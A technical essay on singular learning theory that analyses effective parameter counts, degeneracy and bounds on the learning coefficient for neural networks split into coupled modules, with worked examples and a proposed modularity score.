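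Kurumadani's example has two parameters. The model picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice, and both coins are actually fair. The parameter θ₁ changes the average chance of heads, while θ₂ shifts the two coins' chances in opposite directions. To leading order, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴, so the Hessian has rank 1 but the effective parameter count is 3/2.

ReLU units add a further difficulty because their slope jumps when they switch on. *Curvature in the Looking-Glass* (2024) reports that the Hessian does not always approximate the curvature of the loss well near such jumps. On a finite dataset, a ReLU network is smooth very close to θ* unless some preactivation is exactly zero. But a weight change permitted by a finite loss tolerance can be large enough to switch units on or off.

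### Directions that are only nearly flat

Trained networks rarely have activation dimensions with exactly zero variation. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore rotate the activations into their principal components and measure each component's root mean square over the dataset, σ. If the Jacobians are of ordinary size, a weight on a component can change by about √ε/σ before the loss rises by ε. For a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁶, the weight can change by about 0.001 if σ = 1, and by about 1 if σ = 0.001. Bushnaq and colleagues treat components with σ below √ε as absent, and each one lowers the effective parameter count by the width of the next layer.

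An average over the dataset can hide weights that matter a great deal on a few inputs. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested what such weights do in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they computed the Gram matrix of the input activations and the Gram matrix of the output gradients. A pair of eigenvectors, one from each Gram matrix, defines a weight direction, and the product of their eigenvalues approximates the curvature along it if activations and gradients are treated as independent. In three layers, they deleted the components of the weights along the flattest directions and kept those that made up 60% of the total curvature.

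| Task | Performance left after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that each memorised passage relies on directions that few other inputs use, so the average curvature along those directions is low.

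The edit was large and raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8, so it did not test directions that are free at a strict tolerance. But it does show that the effective parameter count depends on the dataset as well as on ε. A behavioural loss averaged over general text may be almost insensitive to parameters that the model needs for arithmetic.

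### ReLU units that fire together

A ReLU unit outputs its preactivation when that is positive and zero otherwise. Bushnaq and colleagues call two units in a layer synchronised if they are on for exactly the same data points. A block of synchronised units acts as a linear map when it is on and contributes nothing when it is off, so the rest of the network depends only on the product of the block's outgoing and incoming weights:

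W_out · W_in = (W_out C⁻¹) · (C W_in)

C can be any invertible matrix that doesn't switch a unit on or off at any data point. Non-negative entries guarantee that no unit switches. For a block of |S| units, C has |S|² entries, and each gives a free direction if the incoming weights have full rank. The layer then has Σ|S|² free directions, summed over its blocks.

A unit that is synchronised with no other forms a block of one. It has one free direction, because multiplying any ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's output. A layer of 100 units therefore has 100 free directions if no two units are synchronised, 1,000 if they form ten blocks of ten, and 10,000 if they are all synchronised. In the last case the two weight matrices act as a single matrix, so a linear layer adds nothing to the effective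 parameter count.

Some of these directions may already appear in the count for dependent activations. To avoid counting them twice, Bushnaq and colleagues replace |S| by s, the number of dimensions that the block's preactivations span, so that each block adds s² further directions. This correction removes too many. For example, suppose one input feeds two ReLU units, which are both on when the input is positive, and the units feed two outputs through an invertible 2-by-2 matrix. The network has six weights, but its behaviour depends on only two numbers, the slopes of the two outputs, so four directions are free. The two units' activations are proportional, which accounts for two free directions, one per output. The preactivations span one dimension, so the corrected formula adds 1² = 1, for a total of three. The fourth cannot come from the Jacobians, because the outgoing matrix is invertible.

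The count is correct if each block adds |S|·s. A change in C has a new effect only through its action on the s dimensions of preactivations, and it can map each of them to any combination of the |S| units. In the example, this adds 2 × 1 = 2.

Exact synchronisation is probably rare in real networks. If two units differ on only a few data points, mixing them raises the loss slightly, so the direction may still count as free at a finite tolerance. Similarly, if two attention heads always attend to the same positions, mixing their value vectors adds 2d² free directions, where d is the dimension of a head, provided their value matrices have full rank. A weight between two units in consecutive layers is also free if the units never fire together. Grigsby and colleagues point out that such a weight has no effect, because at least one of the two units outputs zero on every input.

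### From free directions to missing connections

These sources of degeneracy matter to the case for modular networks because free weights make it possible to remove connections. In the 100-by-100 layer, there are ten units whose activations span the 10 dimensions. The activations of the other 90 are linear combinations of these, so their outgoing weights can be absorbed into those of the ten. This sets 9,000 weights to zero and disconnects the 90 units from the next layer without changing the output on the dataset. For synchronised units, Bushnaq and colleagues use a change of coordinates that turns a block of the weight matrix into the identity, which removes further interactions. Their more practical method, the interaction basis, also drops dimensions that don't affect the output.

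A network with fewer connections is not necessarily modular, since the ten remaining units may still feed all 100 units of the next layer. Even if the network has two separate modules, an activation in one may always equal an activation in the other. Shifting a unit's weight from one of these activations to the other then connects the modules without changing the loss. The same free direction can therefore contain both a network with separate modules and a network with a link between them.

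### The 2022 argument about orthogonal features

Bushnaq had worked on the same Hessian two years earlier. CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, considered a network trained to perfect loss and asked what makes the region of low loss around it broad. Their example has one input and three parameters:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x

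The network's gradient is (1, x, cos x), and CallumMcDougall and colleagues call these three functions its features. Up to a constant, each entry of the Hessian is the inner product of two features, which is the sum of their product over the dataset. Two features are orthogonal if this sum is zero. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are then orthogonal combinations of features, and the eigenvalues measure the size of these combinations. They concluded that, to second order, a solution is broader when it has fewer and smaller independent features.

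For instance, if the dataset contains only x = −1 and x = 1, cos x equals 0.54 at both points and is no longer independent of the constant feature. Raising θ₂ by 1 and lowering θ₀ by 0.54 then leaves both outputs unchanged.

In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), Vivek Hebbar approached the same matrix by comparing data points instead of parameters. Hebbar took the gradient of the output on each training input and showed that dependences among these gradients lower the rank of the Hessian. Hebbar argued that these dependences usually arise when a network discards information that distinguishes its inputs. In early experiments with about 20 parameters and four data points, however, the dimension of the set of solutions was a poor predictor of which solution training would find.

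Spencer Becker-Kahn, a mathematician who commented on both posts, raised three objections to the derivation by CallumMcDougall and colleagues. The first was that it treats the output as a single number. With several outputs, a matrix of the loss's second derivatives sits between the two gradients, and the plain inner products appear only for losses such as squared error. Bushnaq conceded that the post should have said this, but asked whether any loss used in practice has cross terms between outputs. Without them, the matrix would only weight some outputs more than others. Becker-Kahn then agreed that the issue mattered less than it had first seemed.

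The softmax in language models produces cross terms. These change which features are orthogonal and how large the features are, but any dependence among the gradients still gives a zero eigenvalue. The 2024 behavioural loss uses squared error, so it does not have these cross terms.

Becker-Kahn also objected that the example is linear in its parameters, so its gradient is the same at every parameter setting, whereas in general the gradient changes with the parameters. Bushnaq replied that the derivation only needs the gradient at the solution. If earlier layers approximate cos x, the approximation enters the calculation as cos x, however many parameters went into it. That is right for the Hessian, but there is still a gap in the argument, because a zero eigenvalue always means a free direction when the network is linear in its parameters but may not otherwise, as the output p₁ + p₂² shows.

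The remaining dispute was over the word "feature". Becker-Kahn suspected that the post used it to mean an entry of the gradient. Bushnaq meant what interpretability researchers usually mean, a function from the network's input to the activation of a neuron or a combination of neurons. The two meanings agree in the final layer of a network with one output, but in earlier layers the gradient also contains the Jacobian. The 2024 paper treats activations and Jacobians separately, which avoids the confusion and also shows that only dependences among activations are sure to give free directions.

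In a comment on Hebbar's post, Becker-Kahn doubted more generally that the mathematics would lead to a substantial conclusion about deep learning, because it consists of standard facts about smooth functions. This objection applies to the Gram matrix, which any model with squared error has. It applies less to the later counts, which depend on how weights multiply activations and on ReLU units being linear when active.

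## Two modules joined by a few signals

Most parts of a network exchange some information, so Bushnaq and colleagues next let module M₂ read a few activations from module M₁. These signals, v₁ to v_m, are called the mediating variables. A weight in M₁ can now change M₁'s own output and, through these signals, the output of M₂.

For example, suppose M₁ has two weights, p and q. Its own output is p·x₁ and its signal is v = q·x₁. If M₂ does not read v, q is free because nothing depends on it. If M₂ reads v, changing q usually changes M₂'s output.

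### The constrained loss

Bushnaq and colleagues picture M₁ as a graph that meets the rest of the network in three places: its inputs, its outputs and its mediating variables. A change inside M₁ is certain to be harmless only if the outputs and the mediating variables stay the same. They build this condition into a constrained loss:

L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σ_i Σ_x (v_i(θ₁, x) − v_i(θ₁*, x))²

The first term is M₁'s own loss, as for separate modules. The second is the mean squared change in each signal, summed over the m signals. The constrained loss is zero only if M₁'s output and every signal keep their reference values on every data point. In the example, if the mean of x₁² is 1, the constrained loss is (p − p*)² + (q − q*)², so M₁'s effective parameter count rises from 1 to 2.

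M₂ has an ordinary loss, L₂(θ₂), which measures how M₂'s output changes with θ₂. The signals and the cross-connections that carry them stay fixed at their reference values.

Let λ₁,C and λ₂ be the learning coefficients of these two losses. Bushnaq and colleagues state that the effective parameter count of the whole network is exactly 2(λ₁,C + λ₂). They argue that moving along a free direction of the constrained loss leaves every signal unchanged, so it cannot affect the free directions of M₂. This argument is correct, but it covers only directions that lie inside one module. The network may also have free directions along which both modules change and the two effects cancel in the output. The sum leaves these out, so in general it is only an upper bound on λ.

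### Why the sum is an upper bound

Write v for the current signals and v* for the reference signals. The joint loss is

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L₁(θ₁) + average of ‖M₂(θ₂, v) − M₂(θ₂*, v*)‖²

The change in M₂'s output has two parts, one from the signals and one from M₂'s own weights:

M₂(θ₂, v) − M₂(θ₂*, v*) = [M₂(θ₂, v) − M₂(θ₂, v*)] + [M₂(θ₂, v*) − M₂(θ₂*, v*)]

Suppose M₂ responds to its signals in a Lipschitz way, which means that a change of size δ in the signals changes its output by at most Kδ for some constant K. The first bracket is then at most K‖v − v*‖. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so

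L ≤ L₁ + 2K² · average of ‖v − v*‖² + 2L₂ ≤ C · (L₁,C + L₂)

where C is the larger of 2 and 2K². Any setting with L₁,C + L₂ below ε/C therefore has a joint loss below ε. The joint low-loss region is at least as large as the region for the sum at a slightly stricter tolerance, and a constant factor in the tolerance does not affect the exponent. Lin states this as a general rule: if one loss is at most a constant times another, its coefficient is no higher. The constrained loss and L₂ have no parameters in common, so their coefficients add, and

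λ ≤ λ₁,C + λ₂

The Lipschitz condition only has to hold near the reference network and on the dataset. Modules built from ReLU, tanh and other common activation functions satisfy it, because none of these functions has an infinite slope. The bound can fail without the Lipschitz condition. For example, suppose v = θ₁ with a reference value of zero, and M₂ outputs the square root of |v|. The joint loss is |θ₁|, which gives λ = 1, but the constrained loss is θ₁², which gives λ = 1/2.

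The constant C matters more at a finite tolerance than in the limit. For ε = 10⁻⁶, it can shift the bound by about 5% if K = 1 and by about 38% if K = 10. A module that strongly amplifies its signals therefore has a much looser bound at the tolerances used in practice, even though the limiting exponent is the same.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that links in both directions would need a second constrained loss, for M₂. The upper bound extends to this case because the signals in a layered network cross between the modules at successive layers, so we can bound the errors one crossing at a time. Each crossing multiplies the earlier errors by at most a constant, so a finite number of crossings gives a finite C.

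### Compensation between modules

The smallest example in which the bound is too high has one weight in each module. M₁ sends the signal v = θ₁x and has no output of its own. A cross-connection with a fixed weight of 1 carries v into M₂, which outputs θ₂v. If x has an average square of 1 and the reference network multiplies its input by c, the joint loss is

L = (θ₁θ₂ − c)²

For c ≠ 0, the solutions form a smooth curve, the hyperbola θ₁θ₂ = c. The low-loss region near any point on it is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. The constrained loss is (θ₁ − θ₁*)², and M₂'s loss is a constant times (θ₂ − θ₂*)². Each of these losses also has λ = 1/2, so the two values sum to 1. The network therefore has one effective parameter, while the upper bound is two.

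The missing free direction runs along the hyperbola. Doubling θ₁ and halving θ₂ leaves the output unchanged. Neither module has this freedom by itself, because doubling θ₁ alone changes the signal, which raises the constrained loss, and halving θ₂ alone changes the output, which raises L₂.

The sum is exact if M₁'s output determines the signals. Suppose the network in the example also outputs v. The joint loss becomes (θ₁ − θ₁*)² + (θ₁θ₂ − c)², and λ is 1, equal to the sum. More generally, suppose the average of ‖v − v*‖² is at most a constant times L₁. If the joint loss is small, the signals have hardly changed, so any remaining change in M₂'s output must come from θ₂. By the same split as before, L₁,C + L₂ is at most a constant times L, and the two coefficients are equal. Compensation is therefore possible only if the signals can change without changing M₁'s output.

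### What one signal costs

Bushnaq and colleagues describe each mediating variable as an additional constraint on M₁, and conclude that two modules joined by a single variable have an effective parameter count only slightly above that of separate modules. But under the constrained loss, a signal must keep its value on every data point. Preserving one signal therefore means preserving a whole function of the input, and how much this adds to the effective parameter count depends on the function.

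Suppose M₁ computes its signal v from three inputs with a weight vector a, so v depends on a·x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃. Suppose also that the inputs are spread over a region around the origin and that v is M₁'s only output. The constrained loss then contains only the change in v.

| Signal | Reference weights | Effective parameters needed to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| a·x | any | 3 |
| tanh(a·x) | any | 3 |
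| (a·x)² | a ≠ 0 | 3 |
| (a·x)² | a = 0 | 3/2 |
| ReLU(a·x) | a ≠ 0 | 3 |
| ReLU(a·x + b) | b so negative that the unit never fires | 0 |

The slope of tanh has a positive minimum on any bounded range, so a small change in a·x changes tanh(a·x) by a comparable amount. The constrained loss therefore stays within constant factors of ‖a − a*‖², which gives λ = 3/2 and a count of 3. This holds even at a = 0, where the signal is zero on every input.

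The square has zero slope at zero, so at a = 0 the constrained loss, which is the average of (a·x)⁴, grows as ‖a‖⁴. Each of the three weights can then range over about ε^(1/4), so the volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), which gives λ = 3/4 and a count of 3/2. This follows the pattern of Kurumadani's counting rule, in which a parameter whose effect first appears at order m counts as 1/m. When a ≠ 0, small changes in a affect the signal at first order, and the count returns to 3.

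A ReLU unit that never fires outputs a constant zero, and small changes to its weights don't alter that. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives an example with two non-negative inputs and a unit whose preactivation is −x₁ − x₂ − 1. The preactivation is always negative, so Aoyagi removes the unit before computing λ. The unit's two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight add nothing to λ.

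Between these extremes, the number of effective parameters a ReLU signal uses depends on the data. A unit without a bias uses one for each dimension spanned by the inputs on which it fires, as long as no input lies exactly on its threshold. If those inputs lie in a plane, it uses two, and if they lie on a line, it uses one. If the inputs are non-negative, as the activations of an earlier ReLU layer are, and a = 0, every weight vector with three negative entries keeps the unit's output at zero. These vectors fill an eighth of any small ball around zero, so the low-loss volume does not shrink to zero and the signal uses no effective parameters.

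Kurumadani quotes a theorem of Watanabe's that 2λ is never higher than the number of parameters. One signal's contribution to 2λ can therefore range from zero to the number of weights used to compute it, which could be most of the weights in a deep module. Suppose v is a weighted sum of ten tanh units, each with three input weights and one output weight. Kurumadani finds that all 40 weights count toward 2λ under mild conditions: no input weight vector is zero, no two are equal or opposite, all the output weights are nonzero, and the inputs have a continuous density around the origin. M₁ then has a count of 40 if M₂ reads v, and 0 if it does not, because M₁ has no output of its own.

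A signal adds fewer effective parameters when M₁ already has to preserve some of the same information. If M₁ also outputs a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, this output fixes two of the three weights, so a signal tanh(a·x) adds only one more effective parameter. A second signal computed from the same weights, such as tanh(2a·x), adds none. Two signals computed from separate sets of three weights add six. The number of signals is therefore a poor measure of how many effective parameters a link between modules adds.

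### When the second module rescales the signal

Suppose M₂ multiplies the signal by a weight w, so the network outputs w·σ(a·x), where σ is the function that produces the signal. Suppose also that a and w are both nonzero in the reference network. Preserving the signal contributes 3/2 to λ for a linear, squared, ReLU or tanh signal, and M₂'s one weight adds 1/2, so the bound is 2 in each case.

The exact coefficient depends on σ. For a linear signal, the output is (wa)·x, which depends on the parameters only through the three entries of the vector wa, so λ is 3/2. Aoyagi's formula for linear networks gives the same value. For a ReLU signal, multiplying a by a positive number t and dividing w by t leaves the output unchanged, so λ is again 3/2. For a squared signal, the output is unchanged if w is divided by t² instead, and the value of λ follows from a theorem by Graziani for networks with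 polynomial activations. Away from degenerate points, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries, which here is (4 − 1)/2.

For a tanh signal, λ is 2 and the bound is exact. Stretching the input of tanh changes the shape of its output, which no single factor w can undo. We can see which other functions behave like this by asking when a small change in a can cancel a small change in w. Write s for a·x. If w falls by a small fraction, the signal has to rise by the same fraction on every input. Increasing a by a fraction η changes the signal by η·s·σ′(s), so the two changes can cancel only if

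s·σ′(s) = k·σ(s)

for some constant k. The solutions are power functions c·s^k, with possibly different constants c for positive and negative s. They include the linear, squared and ReLU signals. For tanh, the ratio s·σ′(s)/σ(s) is 0.99 at s = 0.1 and 0.55 at s = 1, so no single k works on inputs that vary in size. Changing a in a different direction does not help, because the effect then depends on other combinations of the inputs. If the unit has a bias, exponentials also allow compensation, since raising the bias multiplies the signal by a constant.

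The exact coefficient can make tanh look more different from a linear function than it is in practice. If w = 1 and a·x stays between −0.1 and 0.1, doubling a and halving w changes the output by at most about 0.001, so the loss rises by less than 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ permits this change, and the compensation is nearly free over a wide range. Swish, a smooth function that resembles ReLU away from zero, meets Kurumadani's conditions and so reaches the bound exactly, but it can also have an almost free rescaling where it is close to a ReLU.

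A small dataset can also let changes in a compensate for changes in w. If it contains only three linearly independent inputs, we can choose three changes in a to cancel the effect of any small change in w, whatever the slopes of tanh on those inputs. The tanh network then has λ = 3/2, like the linear one. With more varied inputs, the same change in a has to cancel the effect on all of them.

The comparison also changes if a or w is zero in the reference network.

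| a | w | λ, linear signal | λ, tanh signal | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonzero | nonzero | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |
| zero | nonzero | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| nonzero | zero | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| zero | zero | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

If w is zero, M₂ does not respond to the signal, and a can change without affecting the output. The constrained loss still counts the three parameters needed to preserve the signal, because it does not depend on how strongly M₂ responds. This makes the bound too high for tanh as well. If a is zero and w is not, the signal is zero, so small changes in w have no effect and M₂ adds nothing to the bound.

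In a ReLU network, we can sometimes rescale a signal between modules even when the cross-connection weights are fixed. Normally we would compensate by dividing the sending unit's outgoing weights, but since those are fixed here, we compensate one layer later. Suppose a ReLU unit in M₂ reads v. We can multiply v, the unit's bias and its other incoming weights by t, then divide its outgoing weights by t. If the unit reads two signals, we have to scale both by the same factor, which leaves one free direction for the pair. If M₂ passes the signal straight to the output, no later weight can compensate.

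### Several signals at once

With several signals, M₂ can sometimes compensate for changes that mix them as well as for changes of scale. Suppose M₁ sends four signals, each with its own three-dimensional weight vector, and M₂ outputs the weighted sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄. Suppose also that all the weights are nonzero and have no special relation to one another.

| Signals | Count for preserving them | Count for M₂ | Bound on the total | Actual total |
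|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 12 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| squared | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| ReLU | 12 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| tanh | 12 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

Four linear signals combine into a single linear function of three inputs, which has only three coefficients, so the network's count is 3 however many signals M₁ sends. M₂'s own count is also 3, because four linear functions of three inputs are linearly dependent, which leaves one combination of the four w's free.

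Four squared signals combine into a quadratic function of three inputs, which has six coefficients, three for the squares and three for the products. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives this kind of count for networks with squared units. Here each unit contributes three effective parameters, after removing the freedom to rescale it, until the total reaches six, the number of coefficients in the output. Ten squared signals would also give six effective parameters, but the bound would be 36.

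The ReLU signals have thresholds in different places, so a change in one cannot have the same effect as a change in another. Only the four rescalings remain, and they lower the total from 16 to 12. No compensation is possible for the tanh signals under the same conditions as before.

Compensation can also lower λ without rescaling. Let M₁ be a d × d matrix B that produces d signals v = Bx, and let M₂ be a d × d matrix A that outputs Av. Both matrices are zero in the reference network. Keeping all the signals at zero requires fixing all d² entries of B at zero. M₂ then receives only zeros, so A can take any value. The bound on λ is therefore d²/2. Kurumadani gives the exact value as 3d²/8 when d is even.

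For d = 10, the bound allows 100 effective parameters, but the network has only 75. We can recover that number by counting solutions in which both matrices are nonzero:

1. Choose a five-dimensional subspace of the ten-dimensional space of signals.
2. Let B produce only signals in that subspace, which leaves 50 of its 100 dimensions free.
3. Let A ignore every signal in the subspace, which also leaves 50 dimensions free.
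4. Varying the subspace itself adds 25 more free dimensions.

In total, 125 of the 200 dimensions are free and the other 75 are not. The constrained loss excludes these solutions because it allows only changes that keep the signals at zero, whereas here M₁ sends signals that M₂ does not use.

Counting the dimensions of the solution set in this way gives the exact λ for deep linear networks, but only an upper bound for networks in general. Hitchcock and Hoogland point this out and warn that linear networks do not show the full degeneracy possible. For example, only one weight vector exactly preserves the squared signal with a = 0, so counting solutions would give three effective parameters, but the correct number is 3/2.

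### What the bound proves about strongly coupled networks

The bound is most useful when preserving the signals adds little to M₁'s effective parameter count. The linked network's count is then at most slightly above the sum of the counts for the two modules without the link. Compensation cannot weaken this conclusion, because it only lowers the true count further.

Strongly coupled modules can have a high upper bound on λ even when λ itself is low. For example, the network with four linear signals has a bound of 15 but an effective parameter count of 3, the lowest in the table. Proving that coupling makes a network less degenerate requires a lower bound on λ. The joint loss is never smaller than L₁, so λ is at least λ₁, but this bound doesn't measure how much the link adds to λ. If the loss is analytic, half the rank of the Hessian is a stronger lower bound. With four tanh signals, the Hessian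 has rank 16, which confirms that none of the 16 weights is free.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not make a general claim about modular networks because they have not analysed changes to the cross-connections. They also say they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an advantage of their own. Compensation may be such a reason, and it occurs even when the cross-connections are fixed.

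How much it matters depends on the type of signal. A ReLU signal computed from 1,000 inputs can add 1,000 effective parameters, and the freedom to rescale it removes only one. For such signals, the bound is nearly exact when the weights are nonzero and the inputs varied, and rescaling does little to change the case for modularity. Linear signals can remove far more effective parameters. Suppose the boundary between two modules ran between two matrices in an attention head that affect the output only through their product, and 64 activations passed from one module to the other. If both matrices had full rank, the modules could compensate for each other in 64² = 4,096 independent directions.

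Those directions remain if the boundary moves. When both matrices belong to the same module, the compensation happens inside it, and that module's coefficient already includes it. The bound for the same network can therefore be loose under one division into modules and tight under another. The sum is an upper bound for every division that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so the lowest sum gives the best estimate of how degenerate the network is with its cross-connections fixed, provided all the divisions compared fix the same weights.

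## Links that are weak but not absent

The constrained loss treats every mediating variable the same, however weakly the second module depends on it. In real networks, some links are much stronger than others. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore ask whether one strong link couples two modules more than two weak links do.

We cannot answer this with the learning coefficient λ. For example, a module M₁ might compute a signal v = qx from a single weight q and have no output of its own, while M₂ passes w·v to the output, where w is a fixed cross-connection. If the mean of x² is 1, the behavioural loss is w²(q − q*)², so q can move by √ε/w in either direction from q* before the loss exceeds ε. If q can move by at most 1 in either direction, the fraction of its range that keeps the loss within ε is √ε/w when ε is below w², and 1 otherwise.

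For any nonzero w, this share shrinks like ε^(1/2) once ε is small enough, so the link adds one effective parameter. A link of strength 10⁻⁹ adds as much as a link of strength 1, because w changes only a constant factor. Weak coupling can therefore lower the effective parameter count only at a finite tolerance.

### The tolerance that a dataset implies

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* derives how the tolerance should depend on the amount of data. A sender transmits a dataset by first describing a network and then encoding the data with its predictions. Describing the network to within ε takes a message of length −log V(ε), up to a constant, because larger regions of parameter space get shorter labels. The imprecision then lengthens the encoded data by about nε. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the total cost is

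λ log(1/ε) + nε

This is smallest at ε = λ/n, so the best tolerance scales as 1/n. A stricter tolerance would specify the weights more exactly than n data points can justify. In the example above, the link stops mattering when w² falls to about 1/n, which is a strength of about 0.001 for a million data points.

Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, calculated the expected error on new data near this threshold. Their model computes a signal from N trainable weights and multiplies it by one more trainable weight, which acts much like a link. The true signal has strength s/√n for a dataset of n examples, so it fades as the dataset grows. They found an expected error of C/(2n), which makes C a kind of effective parameter count.

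C is 1 when s = 0 and gradually approaches N as s grows. For N = 6, the approximation for large s gives 5.85 at s = 10. C can also exceed N. With N = 2, it is greater than 2 once s is above about 2.8, so a fairly weak signal can cause slightly more prediction error than a strong one.

### The coefficient at a chosen tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues define the learning coefficient at a finite tolerance as the slope of log V against log ε:

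λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε

The effective parameter count is then 2λ(ε), and letting ε go to zero recovers the usual definition. They illustrate it with a loss that has a single parameter w and a small constant c:

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. The change from one regime to the other therefore comes at a tolerance of order c⁴:

- If ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) ≈ 1/4.
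- If ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2√ε/c and λ(ε) ≈ 1/2.

The paper gives c^(1/4) as the scale of ε at which the change occurs and 2√ε/c² as the volume at small ε. Both expressions are mistaken, though the errors don't affect the two values of λ. For c = 0.1, the first expression puts the change near ε = 0.56 instead of near 0.0001.

The exact slope is (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²), where w is now the largest value within the tolerance. For c = 0.1 it gives:

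| Largest allowed w | Tolerance ε | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00000101 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.251 | 0.50 |

The change spans about six powers of ten in ε. A measurement at a single tolerance in this range would match neither the quadratic nor the quartic value.

### What a weak link costs

To include the strength of each link, Bushnaq and colleagues weight the terms of the constrained loss. If M₂ reads the signal v_i through a weight w_i, a change of δ in the signal changes M₂'s input by w_i·δ and raises the loss in proportion to w_i²δ². The weighted constrained loss is therefore

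L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σ_i w_i² Σ_x (v_i(θ₁, x) − v_i(θ₁*, x))²

The cost of one link follows in three steps:

1. To keep the loss below ε, the mean squared change in the signal must stay below ε/w². A link of strength w thus restricts M₁ as much as a link of strength 1 would at the looser tolerance ε/w².
2. Let γ be the number of effective parameters that a link of strength 1 adds. Such a link multiplies the low-loss volume by about ε^(γ/2), so the weaker link multiplies it by (ε/w²)^(γ/2).
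3. Write w as ε^k, so that k = log w / log ε. The factor becomes ε^((1−2k)γ/2), which corresponds to (1 − 2k)γ effective parameters.

When w is below √ε, the looser tolerance exceeds 1. If the signal's range is about 1, the signal can then vary over all of it, and the link imposes no constraint. The table below shows how much the link constrains the signal under this rule at ε = 10⁻⁴. The last column is for a signal computed from three weights.

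| Link strength w | k | Share of the full cost | Effective parameters if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Two links of strength 0.1 therefore count as much as one of strength 1, although it would take ten for their strengths to add up to 1. This equivalence depends on the tolerance ε. At ε = 10⁻⁸, each link of strength 0.1 counts three quarters as much as a link of strength 1, so two of them count for more than one link of strength 1. As ε goes to zero, this fraction approaches 1 for every link, and the strengths no longer matter.

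### Volume and slope

Defining the effective parameter count as twice the slope does not give the factor 1 − 2k. In a given network w is fixed, and for ε below w² the link changes log V by (γ/2)(log ε − 2 log w). The slope of this change is γ/2 whatever the value of w. For ε above w² the slope is zero. A link of 0.1 therefore adds γ to the count at ε = 0.005 and nothing at ε = 0.02.

The rule comes from dividing log V by log ε instead. If V is 1 at ε = 1, this ratio is the average slope of log V against log ε as the tolerance falls from 1 to ε. For a link of strength 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the slope is zero from 1 to 10⁻² and has its full value from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, so the average is half the full value.

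The volume is better than the slope for arguing about what learning favours, because a Bayesian learner's preference for a region depends on V(1/n). The slope only describes how that preference would change with more data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also estimate V itself, and they want to know it at all tolerances.

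Their results show why log V / log ε is not a literal count of parameters. They estimated the probability V that randomly initialized weights behave like the trained Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. For a Kullback-Leibler divergence below ε = 0.01, V was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Twice log V / log ε is then 360 million, more than ten times the number of parameters. Their estimator tends to underestimate volumes, which may explain part of the excess. The rest may come from constant factors, which disappear only as ε goes to zero. Comparing log V between two networks of the same architecture is safer, because many of these factors cancel.

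Two other measures of effective dimension smooth out the sharp cutoff at √ε. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) uses the logarithm of det(1 + κF), where F is a normalised Fisher information matrix and κ grows with the number of data points. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) uses a formula from David MacKay (1992), the sum of h/(h + z) over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian, where z is a constant.

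For a single link with γ = 1, we can take w² as the eigenvalue, 1/ε as κ and ε as z. The determinant then gives a smooth version of the volume rule, and MacKay's formula is exactly its slope. At ε = 10⁻⁴:

| w | Volume rule, 1 − 2k | Smooth volume, log(1 + w²/ε) / log(1/ε) | Slope rule | Smooth slope, w²/(w² + ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 | changes here | 0.50 |
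| 0.001 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.01 |

### A score for finding modules

The share 1 − 2k equals log(w/√ε) divided by log(1/√ε). The denominator is the same for every link, so if each link has the same γ, the total cost of the links between modules is proportional to

S = Σ log(w_i/√ε)

where the sum runs over the links between modules that are stronger than √ε. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for circuits by dividing a network's interaction graph into modules so that S is as small as possible.

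The tolerance ε can decide where the boundary goes. Suppose one division cuts a single link of strength 0.5 and another cuts three links of strength 0.05. With base-10 logarithms, S at ε = 10⁻⁴ is 1.70 for the single link and 2.10 for the three, so cutting the strong link scores better. At ε = 10⁻³ the values are 1.20 and 0.60, so cutting the three weak links scores better.

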